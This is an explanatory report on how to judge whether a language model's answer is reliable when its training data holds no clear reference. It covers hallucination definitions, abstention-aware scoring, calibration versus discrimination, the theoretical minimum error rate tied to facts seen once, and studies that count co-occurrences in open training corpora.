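# Measuring Whether an AI Answer Is Reliable When the Training Data Holds No Clear Reference for It

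## What it means for an answer to lack a reference, and how reliability is scored

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large collection of text, called the training corpus. It answers users' questions in fluent prose. Many of its answers are correct, but others are false and read just as well. The two are hardest to tell apart when the corpus contains no clear reference for the answer, meaning no passage that states it.

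Sentences in the training data are not labelled true or false. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the model is trained only on examples of fluent language and has to approximate their patterns, which it does by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. After training, the model has no access to the corpus, and without a search tool it can draw only on the facts retained in its parameters. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) places most factual recall in the network's feed-forward layers, which work roughly like a lookup table that takes a subject as the key and returns an associated attribute as the value. The same computation runs even when no association is stored. If the corpus never mentions a certain person's birthday, it still contains many other birthdays, so the most likely continuation of "she was born on" is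 a date.

The same process produces an answer's tone. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on Classical Chinese and gave it no further tuning. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones, so the network distinguished the two, but its wording did not convey the difference. Phrases of ignorance appeared in 8.3% of responses to familiar questions and 3.5% of responses to unfamiliar ones, because ministers in the old texts habitually call themselves foolish and ignorant before giving a detailed answer. That gap rests on seven snapshots of a single training run, and Chen and colleagues call it only suggestive.

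Commercial chatbots have had extra training that teaches them to hedge, but that training may not give a hedge the same meaning across subjects. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. For each hedging phrase, they measured a model's internal confidence by how consistently it repeated the hedged claim when asked again. With GPT-5, the average for a phrase predicted the consistency of other answers in the same dataset with an error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different dataset, the error rose to 0.26. "Probably" may therefore reflect quite different degrees of consistency in a medical answer and a history answer. Users can also misjudge reliability. Steyvers and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, report that longer explanations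 raised users' confidence in an answer even when they didn't improve its accuracy.

### Five cases

An answer in one and the same tone can belong to any of five cases.

| Case | Example question | What a correct answer can rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Common fact: the corpus states it often | What is the capital of Germany? | Recall |
| Rare fact: the corpus states it once or twice | On which American station did the Canadian television series *To Serve and Protect* first air? | Recall, if training left a usable trace |
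| Derivable fact: the corpus states it nowhere but states what it follows from | How many days lie between the births of Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing? | Recall of two dates, then arithmetic |
| Absent fact: the corpus neither states nor implies it | When was the neighbour's cat born? | Luck |
| Open question: nobody yet knows | Is every even number greater than two the sum of two primes? | New work, or luck |

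*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the television question as typical of tests on very rare subjects. Finding out how many passages in a given corpus answer it requires searching that corpus, and the line between common and rare is gradual. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that recall improves along an S-shaped curve as a model grows and as its training data covers a topic more heavily. At the bottom of the curve, models produce what the paper calls templated fabrication, in which the answer has the right form but invented content. A small model can therefore fail to recall a fact that a large model trained on the same text recalls easily.

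A reference in the corpus does not guarantee a correct answer either. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of the facts when completing the original passage or answering a question placed directly after it. When asked about the same facts without that context, in varied wording and in both directions (who played first at this club, and at which club did this band first play), they failed on 25–33% if they had to answer without intermediate reasoning.

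Derivable facts raise a similar difficulty. A fact is derivable if the corpus contains its premises, but a model may know both premises and still not combine them. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) tested questions that join two facts, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It kept only questions whose subject and answer never occurred together in any of 4.8 billion documents, which stood in for unpublished training corpora. On questions where they knew both facts but had to answer without written steps, the best models of the time succeeded about 80% of the time if the link between the facts was a country and about 6% if it was a year. Models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*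 (2024), models never managed to join invented facts they had learned from separate documents, but had some success when both facts had appeared in the same document.

Absent facts include private matters and events after the corpus ends. Questions about things that do not exist also belong in this category. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked about Storyhouse, a made-up bookshop in Hong Kong, and praises its collection of novels. The right response is to say that it has no information about such a shop. Open questions pose a different problem because they have no ground truth, meaning no accepted answer against which to score a response.

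An answer can be absent from the corpus and still be easy for a person to check. The product of two twelve-digit numbers almost certainly appears nowhere in the corpus, but a calculator can verify it in seconds. The number of chairs in the user's kitchen is also absent, and the user can count them. An answer can also be in the corpus and hard to check, since a model may recall a detail from a web page that its owner has since deleted. Absence affects how the model could have arrived at the answer, while difficulty of checking affects what the reader can do about it. The reader is worst off when both apply, as they do for most open questions, though a proposed solution is sometimes easy to test: anyone with a computer could verify that a given even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes.

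### Truth and support

This report follows OpenAI in defining hallucinations as plausible but false statements generated by language models. A fabrication is a specific, plausible answer that nothing the model has learned supports, whether or not it is true. Supported answers can also be true or false, so there are four combinations.

| | The answer is true | The answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| Something the model learned supports it | Recalled or derived answer | Honest error |
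| Nothing the model learned supports it | Fabrication that is a lucky guess | Fabrication that is a hallucination |

An honest error is an answer that is false because the training text was wrong or out of date. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data ends in September 2023. When asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo. The answer is false but consistent with everything the model could have learned. It counts as a hallucination under the definition above, but not under theirs, which covers only output that conflicts with the training data or the user's input. They call agreement with the world factuality and treat it separately.

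Researchers also differ on whether an error must be stated confidently to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to restrict the word to errors that the model states with no sign of doubt. They examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things.

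A model can give a wrong answer even though it has learned the right one, so a wrong answer does not show that the corpus lacked a reference. Such errors fit the table badly. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates them from errors due to ignorance. Kim and colleagues test for them by rewording the question. If any version with the same meaning brings out the correct answer, the model could access the knowledge and the error was a slip. If ten or so versions all fail and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. An eleventh wording might still succeed, so the share of confabulations is an upper limit on what the model cannot reach.

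### Why a right answer is weak evidence

A correct answer does not prove that the training data contained it, and it is weaker evidence when a guess is more likely to be right. In OpenAI's example, a blind guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being correct. Suppose a model can recall the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses at the other 40. If all the questions ask for birthdays, guessing adds about 0.1 correct answers, so nearly all the correct answers are recalled. If they are yes-or-no questions, guessing adds about 20, so about a quarter of the 80 correct answers are lucky guesses, and nothing in an individual answer shows whether it was recalled or guessed.

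A model can also guess better than chance. "United States" is the correct answer to the question about Johansson's birth year because the 1984 Olympics took place in Los Angeles. But she is American, and her name appears near "United States" in many documents, so a model could produce the right country from that association alone, without using the year 1984. Yang and colleagues found that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to such shortcuts, so they worked hard to remove shortcuts from their own dataset.

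*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares five philosophical accounts of knowledge and retells a standard counterexample to the view that a justified true belief is enough. A man looks into a field, mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is a sheep there, but he can't see it. His belief is true and he has a reason for it, but he is right by luck. Fierro and colleagues suggest that several things might justify a language model's answer, including tracing it to training text, a chain of written reasoning, and a well-calibrated probability. They leave open which of these is good enough.

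Calderon and colleagues use a behavioural test, under which a model knows a fact only if it answers correctly more than half the time on each of four questions about it, two in each direction. This rules out most one-off lucky guesses. It helps less against a fixed bias, because a model that infers "United States" from Johansson's nationality will give the same answer under any wording of the question.

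### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

A model need not answer. An abstention is a response that declines, or that says the answer is not known. The simplest scores count what a model did over a whole set of questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, sort every response into one of four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, the response "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model is not certain of the value is an abstention. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the four counts, the scores are:

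- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Jackson and colleagues call the net score the Omniscience Index. The hallucination rate leaves the correct answers out of the denominator and gives the share of the remaining responses in which the model committed itself to something false. Here are four invented models on 100 questions, with no partially correct answers:

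| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40% | 50% | 10 | 43% |
| B | 45 | 55 | 0 | 45% | 100% | −10 | 55% |
| C | 90 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 81 | 9% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0 | – |

Model A answers 40 questions correctly, answers 30 incorrectly and skips 30. Wrong answers make up 50% of the 60 questions it didn't get right, and its net score is 40 minus 30, or 10. Model B is the same model but isn't allowed to skip questions, so it guesses on the 30 that model A skipped and gets 5 right. Its accuracy rises from 40% to 45%, which puts it ahead in a ranking by accuracy even though it gives 25 more wrong answers.

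Model C has a hallucination rate of 90%, but a user who receives an answer from it faces a 9% risk of error. The rate is easy to misread because it covers only the cases where the model lacks the right answer, which are rare for C. OpenAI instead divides wrong answers by all questions, which would give model A a rate of 30%. Model D never misleads anyone and is useless, but Jackson and colleagues point out that its net score of 0 would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

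In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. If the chance of being right is *q*, answering scores *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 on average and abstaining scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when *q* is above one half. If a false answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, the break-even point rises to 10/11, or about 91%. To abstain on the right questions, a model needs some estimate of *q* for each one.

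### Calibration and discrimination

Such an estimate is a confidence score, and its quality has two separate parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy, meaning that 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups the answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

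If 200 answers all have 90% confidence and 180 of them are right, calibration is perfect. But each of the 3,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, and a reader who uses the confidence to find the 20 wrong answers will do no better than picking at random. Yona and colleagues make the same point with a constant confidence of 0.6. The next table compares this signal with two other invented ones for the same 200 answers.

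| Confidence scores | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Wrong answers among the 40 with lowest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 200 | 0 | 0.50 | 4 on average |
| 95% for 160 (152 of them right), 70% for 40 (28 right) | 0 | 0.72 | 12 |
| 30% for the 180 right answers, 20% for the 20 wrong ones | 0.65 | 1.00 | 20 |

The middle signal is as well calibrated as the constant one and much more useful. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,824 of its 3,600 pairs, ties in 1,552 and has the lower confidence in 224, which gives 0.72. The last signal ranks the answers perfectly even though its numbers are absurd, so checking the answers marked 20% finds every error. Models' reports of their own confidence are often off in scale, so *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC, which doesn't change when the numbers are rescaled.

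*Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports chance-level discrimination for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.500, when the model gave its confidence before solving the problem. When it gave its confidence afterwards, the AUROC was 0.791. Each figure has a margin of about 0.09. For factual questions, Yona and colleagues find that published values cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also removes 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only from about 0.95. These figures depend on the shape of the simulated scores, and two signals with equal AUROC can lose different shares of correct answers, so Yona and colleagues advise researchers to publish the whole curve of errors against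 lost answers.

Both the counts and the confidence measures need ground truth. Nobody has it for an open question, and someone must first find it for a rare or private fact. Test builders therefore lean towards facts that are easy to look up, many of which the corpus states often, so a score from such a test can hide how the model does on questions without a clear reference. The 200 answers at 90% confidence in the earlier example could include 100 about common facts, with 99 right, and 100 about rare facts, with 81 right. The total would still be 180 right, and calibration over the whole set would still be perfect, but 19 of the 20 errors would be about rare facts, where the model's confidence should have been 81%.

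## Why rarely stated facts lead to confident errors

Models make more errors on rare facts partly for a statistical reason, which would hold even if every sentence in the training corpus were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* after OpenAI released a first version as a preprint in September 2025. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to imitate the corpus. They argue that a model that does this well must produce a certain minimum of false statements about facts that follow no pattern. The rest of their argument concerns later stages, when developers train and compare models using tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

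### From writing statements to judging them

The theory links writing true statements to judging whether a given statement is true by using the model's own probabilities to make that judgment. If the training data gives no basis for telling true statements from false ones, these judgments are unreliable, and a model that imitates the data closely must then write falsehoods.

The simplest version leaves out questions and lets the model produce whole statements, such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1". Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The corpus is a sample from a larger source of text, and p gives the probability that this source yields each statement. By assumption, the source never yields an error. Mistakes in the corpus would probably add to the model's false output, so a minimum error rate derived without them still holds. The trained model has its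 own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability p̂ gives to statements in E.

OpenAI calls the judging task Is-It-Valid. The judge receives one statement at a time. Half the time it is a valid statement from the source, and half the time it is a random member of E. The language model acts as judge by accepting any statement to which p̂ gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejecting the rest. Its share of wrong verdicts is errᵢᵢᵥ. Theorem 1, in the published numbering, is:

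err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. For many kinds of fact, |V| / |E| is tiny. For example, a person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is a calibration gap. Let A be the set of statements that the judge accepts. Then δ is the absolute difference between p̂(A), the probability that the model produces a statement from A, and p(A), the probability that the source does. When both subtracted terms are small, the model's error rate is at least about twice its error rate as a judge.

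The proof bounds the judge's two kinds of mistake, rejecting valid text and accepting errors. Valid text and errors each make up half the test, so 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ equals the share of valid text rejected plus the share of errors accepted. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model writes one of them. The share of valid text rejected is at most δ greater than the probability that the model writes something outside A. Anything outside A is either an error or a valid statement with a probability of at most 1/|E|, and those valid statements have a total probability of at most |V| / |E|. Adding these bounds gives 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ ≤ err + |V| / |E| + δ, which rearranges to the theorem.

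For example, suppose the source states a person's birthday but the corpus doesn't include it, so the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. The judge's only mistake is rejecting the one valid statement, which makes up half the test, so errᵢᵢᵥ is one half. A is empty and δ is zero. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

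If "I don't know" also counts as a valid statement, a model that outputs nothing else has an error rate of zero, although it is no better at judging dates than before. The theorem still holds because the calibration term δ rises to 1, which loosens the bound enough to allow zero errors. δ is 1 because the model always produces a statement from A, its refusal, while the source, which states the date, never does.

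A further theorem adds questions, each with its own valid and invalid responses. The middle term becomes the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of invalid responses to any question.

### Why pretraining keeps the calibration gap small

The argument is useful only if δ is usually small. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂ over the training text, which is high when the model gives the text a low probability. Suppose a model produces statements from A less often than the source does. Multiplying all its probabilities in A by a factor slightly above 1, and rescaling so that the total is still 1, would lower the loss. OpenAI shows that the rate at which the loss changes under this adjustment is exactly δ. A pretrained model with a large δ could therefore still be improved by a very simple adjustment, which training should already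 have made in any network flexible enough to allow it.

This is a modest kind of calibration. It concerns a single threshold, whereas the expected calibration error covers all levels of confidence. Even a model that gives every statement the same probability meets this requirement. The evidence from real systems is indirect. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. But Kalai and Vempala (2023), who proved the first bound of this sort in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, note that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from calibration over the statements a model generates. The bound also becomes weaker when later training moves a model away from the source text, and every commercial chatbot has had such training.

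### Counting the facts that occur once

The theory applies most directly to what OpenAI calls arbitrary facts. In the formal model, each question has one correct answer, picked at random from the possible answers and independently of the answers to all other questions. Birthdays come close to this, since knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help predict another person's. Sums are not arbitrary in this way, because a language model can learn the rule for adding numbers.

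For arbitrary facts, a model has no basis for judging anything the corpus leaves out. The minimum error rate therefore depends on how much is missing, which nobody can count directly. Alan Turing devised an estimate for such problems, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be new as the share of past observations that occurred exactly once.

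Suppose the corpus contains 100 mentions of birthdays. Ten famous people account for 80 of them, and 20 other people are mentioned once each. Dividing the 20 single mentions by all 100 gives about a 20% chance that the next mention from the same source will concern someone new. If we removed one of the 100 mentions at random and treated it as the latest, there would be a 20% chance that the person appeared nowhere among the other 99. Dividing by the 30 people instead would give two-thirds, which is too high because the famous ten will also dominate future mentions.

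To get from this share to an error rate, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use a small trick. Nothing the model learns can depend on an answer it has not seen, so one may imagine that chance picks the missing birthdays only after training has ended. The judge's verdicts on them are by then fixed, and on average half will be wrong. Doubling that half, as in Theorem 1, gives back the whole missing share. The result is their Theorem 3. With a probability of at least 99%,

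err ≥ sr − 2 / |E|ₘᵢₙ − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, sr (the singleton rate) is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N, and |E|ₘᵢₙ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Examples in which the training text itself answers "I don't know" do not count towards the singletons, so the result covers a corpus that contains some refusals.

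With only 100 examples, the third term is larger than 6 and the theorem gives no information, so the small corpus above only illustrates the counting. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate of 20%, the second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5. A perfectly calibrated model would then have an error rate of at least 18%.

The bound is also close to the best possible. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe a calibrated procedure that memorises every answer in the training data, picks a random answer to each question it has never seen answered, and abstains exactly as often as the source does. In the same example, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%.

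This procedure makes no mistakes about the 20 people whom the corpus mentions once. All its errors concern people whose birthdays the corpus never gives. The theorem uses the singletons only to estimate how often such people come up, so in terms of the five cases, it counts errors about absent facts rather than rare ones. A real network may also fail to recall facts it saw once, which can push its error rate above the minimum.

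A model that recites random passages from its corpus also makes no errors, but it is poorly calibrated. All of its output is already in the corpus, whereas about 20% of what the source produces next would be new. Its miscalibration, δ, is therefore about 20%, which lowers the minimum error rate to zero.

### What the bound leaves open

The 20% minimum is an average over questions, weighted by how often each one comes up in the source, so individual users can see very different error rates. A user who asks only about the famous ten may never see an error, while one who asks only about people absent from the corpus will see errors in almost every answer. The average also cannot show which birthdays are false. A calibrated model gives each date for an unknown person a probability of around 1/365, but the date it prints does not indicate that probability.

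The rate must be calculated separately for each type of fact. Kalai and Vempala give the example of posts about who ate what, where and when. If half of all such posts stated something found nowhere else, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it described. References to published articles, by contrast, should rarely occur only once, because even an article that nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' websites and in several indexes. The bound therefore gives no statistical reason to expect a model to invent them. Models have nevertheless become notorious for inventing references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. Invented references are thus a poor example of what the theorem explains, though writers often use them to illustrate hallucination.

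Kalai and Vempala ask whether a corpus drawn from the whole web contains many facts that appear only once, and they give three reasons to think it does. Developers work hard to remove duplicates. In many kinds of data, the share of items that occur only once stays constant as the collection grows. Public records such as meeting notes also hold many unremarkable details that nobody repeats. None of these reasons is a measurement, so applying the bound to a given chatbot would require counting the facts that appear only once in its training corpus.

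Theorem 1 also covers errors unrelated to missing facts, because a judge can fail for other reasons. OpenAI gives the example of an old-fashioned model that predicts each word from the previous two. It must give "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" the same ending, because both end in "out of". If "her mind" and "his mind" are the only options, it gets at least half of the endings wrong, however much text it was trained on. Counting letters is a modern example. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and counted one. A better model can remove errors of this type, but it cannot recover a birthday that its training data never contained.

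Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation between facts seen only once in training and false output, using models simple enough to train thousands of them. They took records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and repeated them in varying proportions so that the share of facts seen once ranged from 0% to 100%. Each model learned from 10,000 records to predict each entry from the one before it, then generated 10,000 records. As the share of facts seen once increased, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

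That line is well below the share of facts seen once, which the bound allows because miscalibration rose too. Miao and Kearns found that the exact proportions shifted with the type of model and the data, so they treat the bound as a guide to the direction of the effect. Their models are also very different from a chatbot. A model that uses only the previous entry has to predict a film's year from its genre alone, so it can give the wrong year even for a film that appears many times in its training data. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal, so its referees were not fully independent.

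The second half of their study uses the calibration term: if hallucination can fall only as miscalibration rises, adding miscalibration on purpose might reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns repeated a small part of the training examples, in some cases only 5%, which made the models overconfident about those facts and less likely to produce anything else. Hallucination fell significantly in 6 of 8 configurations, by up to 40%, and accuracy held steady. Developers usually delete duplicates, and this result suggests that deleting all of them can leave hallucination higher than it needs to be. Repetition makes a model produce well-learned facts more often, but doesn't supply the facts it lacks.

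### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

Pretraining explains why a raw model makes things up, but developers then train it further, partly to stop it from doing so. OpenAI attributes much of the remaining fabrication to how people grade models. Under accuracy scoring, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or an abstention earns zero. A guess with probability *q* of being right therefore earns *q* points on average, so guessing beats saying "I don't know" whenever *q* is above zero, even for a birthday with a 1-in-365 chance.

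The preprint examines ten widely used tests and finds that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. These include MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's fix to a computer program works. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, on which admitting ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer with some invented details. Several of the ten use a language model as the grader, so a confident wrong answer is occasionally marked correct. On this view, adding another hallucination test would change little, because a developer who made a model more cautious to score better on it would lose points on most of the others.

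A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose L points and an abstention earn 0. An answer with a chance *q* of being right then earns on average

*q* − L × (1 − *q*)

This is above zero when *q* × (1 + L) is greater than L, so answering pays only if *q* exceeds the threshold

t = L / (1 + L)

Accuracy scoring is the case L = 0, with a threshold of zero. The net score is the case L = 1, with a threshold of one half. A penalty of 3 puts the threshold at 75% and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. The formula also works in reverse: someone who wants answers only above a confidence t should set the penalty at t / (1 − t). (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

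The four invented models from the earlier table, each with 100 questions, show how much the choice matters.

| Model | Right | Wrong | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 40 | 10 | −50 | −230 |
| B | 45 | 55 | 45 | −10 | −120 | −450 |
| C | 90 | 9 | 90 | 81 | 63 | 9 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B beats A only when errors carry no penalty. At penalties of 3 or more, D, which never answers, beats both. The comparison is slightly unfair to A, which abstained on 30 questions without being told the penalty and might have abstained on more if told it was 9.

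### Stating the penalty in the question

For this reason OpenAI proposes an open rubric, in which the instructions for each question state the penalty for a wrong answer and the confidence above which answering raises the expected score. India's entrance examinations for engineering and medicine already deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and candidates know the rule in advance. Researchers had used penalties in hallucination tests before, but mostly without telling the model. If the penalty is hidden, the designer's choice of penalty determines which model scores best, because higher penalties favour more cautious models. When the penalty is stated, the best policy is always to answer if the chance of being right is above the threshold and otherwise to abstain. The preprint calls this behavioural calibration. An auditor can check it by varying the threshold and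 measuring how right answers and errors change, without asking the model for a probability.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tried this with four frontier models and all 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the guide to their code, describes the design. Under the closed rubric, the models saw only the question. Under the open rubric, they also saw the scoring rule, with a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9. Since the penalty could not affect closed-rubric answers, the researchers collected those answers once and rescored them at each value.

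They ran both versions with and without a consistency check. For the check, they asked the model each question twice and replaced the answer with "I don't know" if the two replies disagreed. A model seldom fabricates the same date twice. When OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, which is in the autumn, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

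Any model that scores below zero under such a rule would have done better by declining every question. A negative score means that more than a quarter of the model's answers were wrong if the penalty is 3, or more than a tenth if it is 9. The share of wrong answers depends on how difficult the questions are, so a score on one test is weak evidence of how often the model errs in everyday use.

A negative score can have two causes. A model may answer even though both its chance of being right and its own estimate of that chance are below the threshold, which accuracy scoring rewards. Or it may answer only when its estimate is above the threshold, but the estimate is too high. A new scoring rule directly addresses the first problem, but the second requires a better measure of confidence. The consistency check provides a rough external measure, because disagreement between two answers suggests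 that the chance of being right is low.

### Objections and replies

OpenAI disputes some writers' view that language models will always hallucinate, a view the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* seems to support. OpenAI's counterexample is a program that never hallucinates because it answers only questions from a fixed list, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and calculations such as 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

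The reply is sound, but the program is useful only for questions on its list. The preprint also cites theorems by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025). They show that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The program does the second. A model can therefore avoid hallucination, but it must leave some questions unanswered that a model more willing to guess would sometimes get right.

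OpenAI argues that greater accuracy alone will not end hallucination. It says accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions cannot be answered regardless of a model's size or its ability to search and reason. Web search reduces hallucination and may well find a fact that the corpus states only once. But when a search finds nothing clear, accuracy scoring still rewards guessing over admitting failure. Many facts missing from the corpus, such as when a neighbour's cat was born, are also missing from the web.

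The bound applies to any system that fits its output to the distribution of the source text, including one that produces whole documents at once, so it does not depend on word-by-word prediction. Writing one word at a time can still leave a model with no honest way to finish a sentence, as when it has already written "Adam Kalai was born on", and OpenAI grants that particular designs can add errors of their own.

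The incentive explanation has weaker support than the bound. The proof shows that guessing beats abstaining under accuracy scoring for a test-taker that maximizes its score. Whether training turns a language model into such a test-taker is an empirical question. The survey of ten tests does not settle it, because a laboratory can publish a model's accuracy on a test without training the model on that test's scoring rule. The open-rubric experiment changes the instructions given to finished models, so it cannot show what caused their behavior. A direct test would train two copies of one model identically, except that only one loses points for wrong answers, and compare how often each makes things up. There are also rival mechanisms. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), cited in the preprint, found that further training on new facts could at first lower a model's hallucination rate and later raise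 it, an effect that does not depend on how abstentions are scored.

Sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is also crude, as OpenAI admits. It counts an answer off by a day the same as one off by a century, and it has no category for a reply like "sometime in autumn", which would have been a true and useful answer to the question about Kalai's birthday.

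## Searching the training data for a reference

Anyone who has a model's training corpus can search it for a reference. The companies behind the best-known chatbots keep their corpora secret, so most of the evidence comes from models whose developers publish theirs, such as OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and Pythia, whose training text is an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile. But nobody can search for every way of stating a fact, so researchers usually count something simpler.

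### Counting documents that mention both names

For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence (*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, 2022). To find these mentions, they ran an entity linker, a program that matches each name in a text to an entry in a database, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same person. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They then grouped trivia questions by document count (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and plotted how accurately language models answered each group.

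Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly at 10 documents and more than 55% at 10,000. People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that the model's lower accuracy on those questions was not due to the questions being harder.

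Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether relevant documents in the training data cause a model to answer more accurately. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a corpus of web pages, and a second model on C4 without the documents relevant to 100 questions from each group, which made up about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the full corpus. Both models did badly on questions with few relevant documents, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare facts.

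A document can also contain both names without being a reference. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. At that rate, a count of ten documents would include about three references. For example, one question asks which New York building by a certain architect was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. A document may name him as the architect of the Chrysler Building without mentioning brick. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts only sentences that contain both names, which excludes many chance co-occurrences but misses facts spread over two sentences.

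Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question with a document count of zero because they thought a linking error was the most likely cause. Their curve therefore starts at one document and leaves out questions that have no reference.

### Repeating the count on open models

Newer studies confirm the general trend. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the people, places and things mentioned in each passage of English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team", then trained models of up to one billion parameters on it. Accuracy tracked the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer more closely than the number that mention either one. The models correctly answered 66% of questions when the two often appeared together, but only 7.4% of the whole question set, which mostly covers rare facts. Larger models learned more of the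 facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages and hardly any more of the others, though even the largest model was small by current standards.

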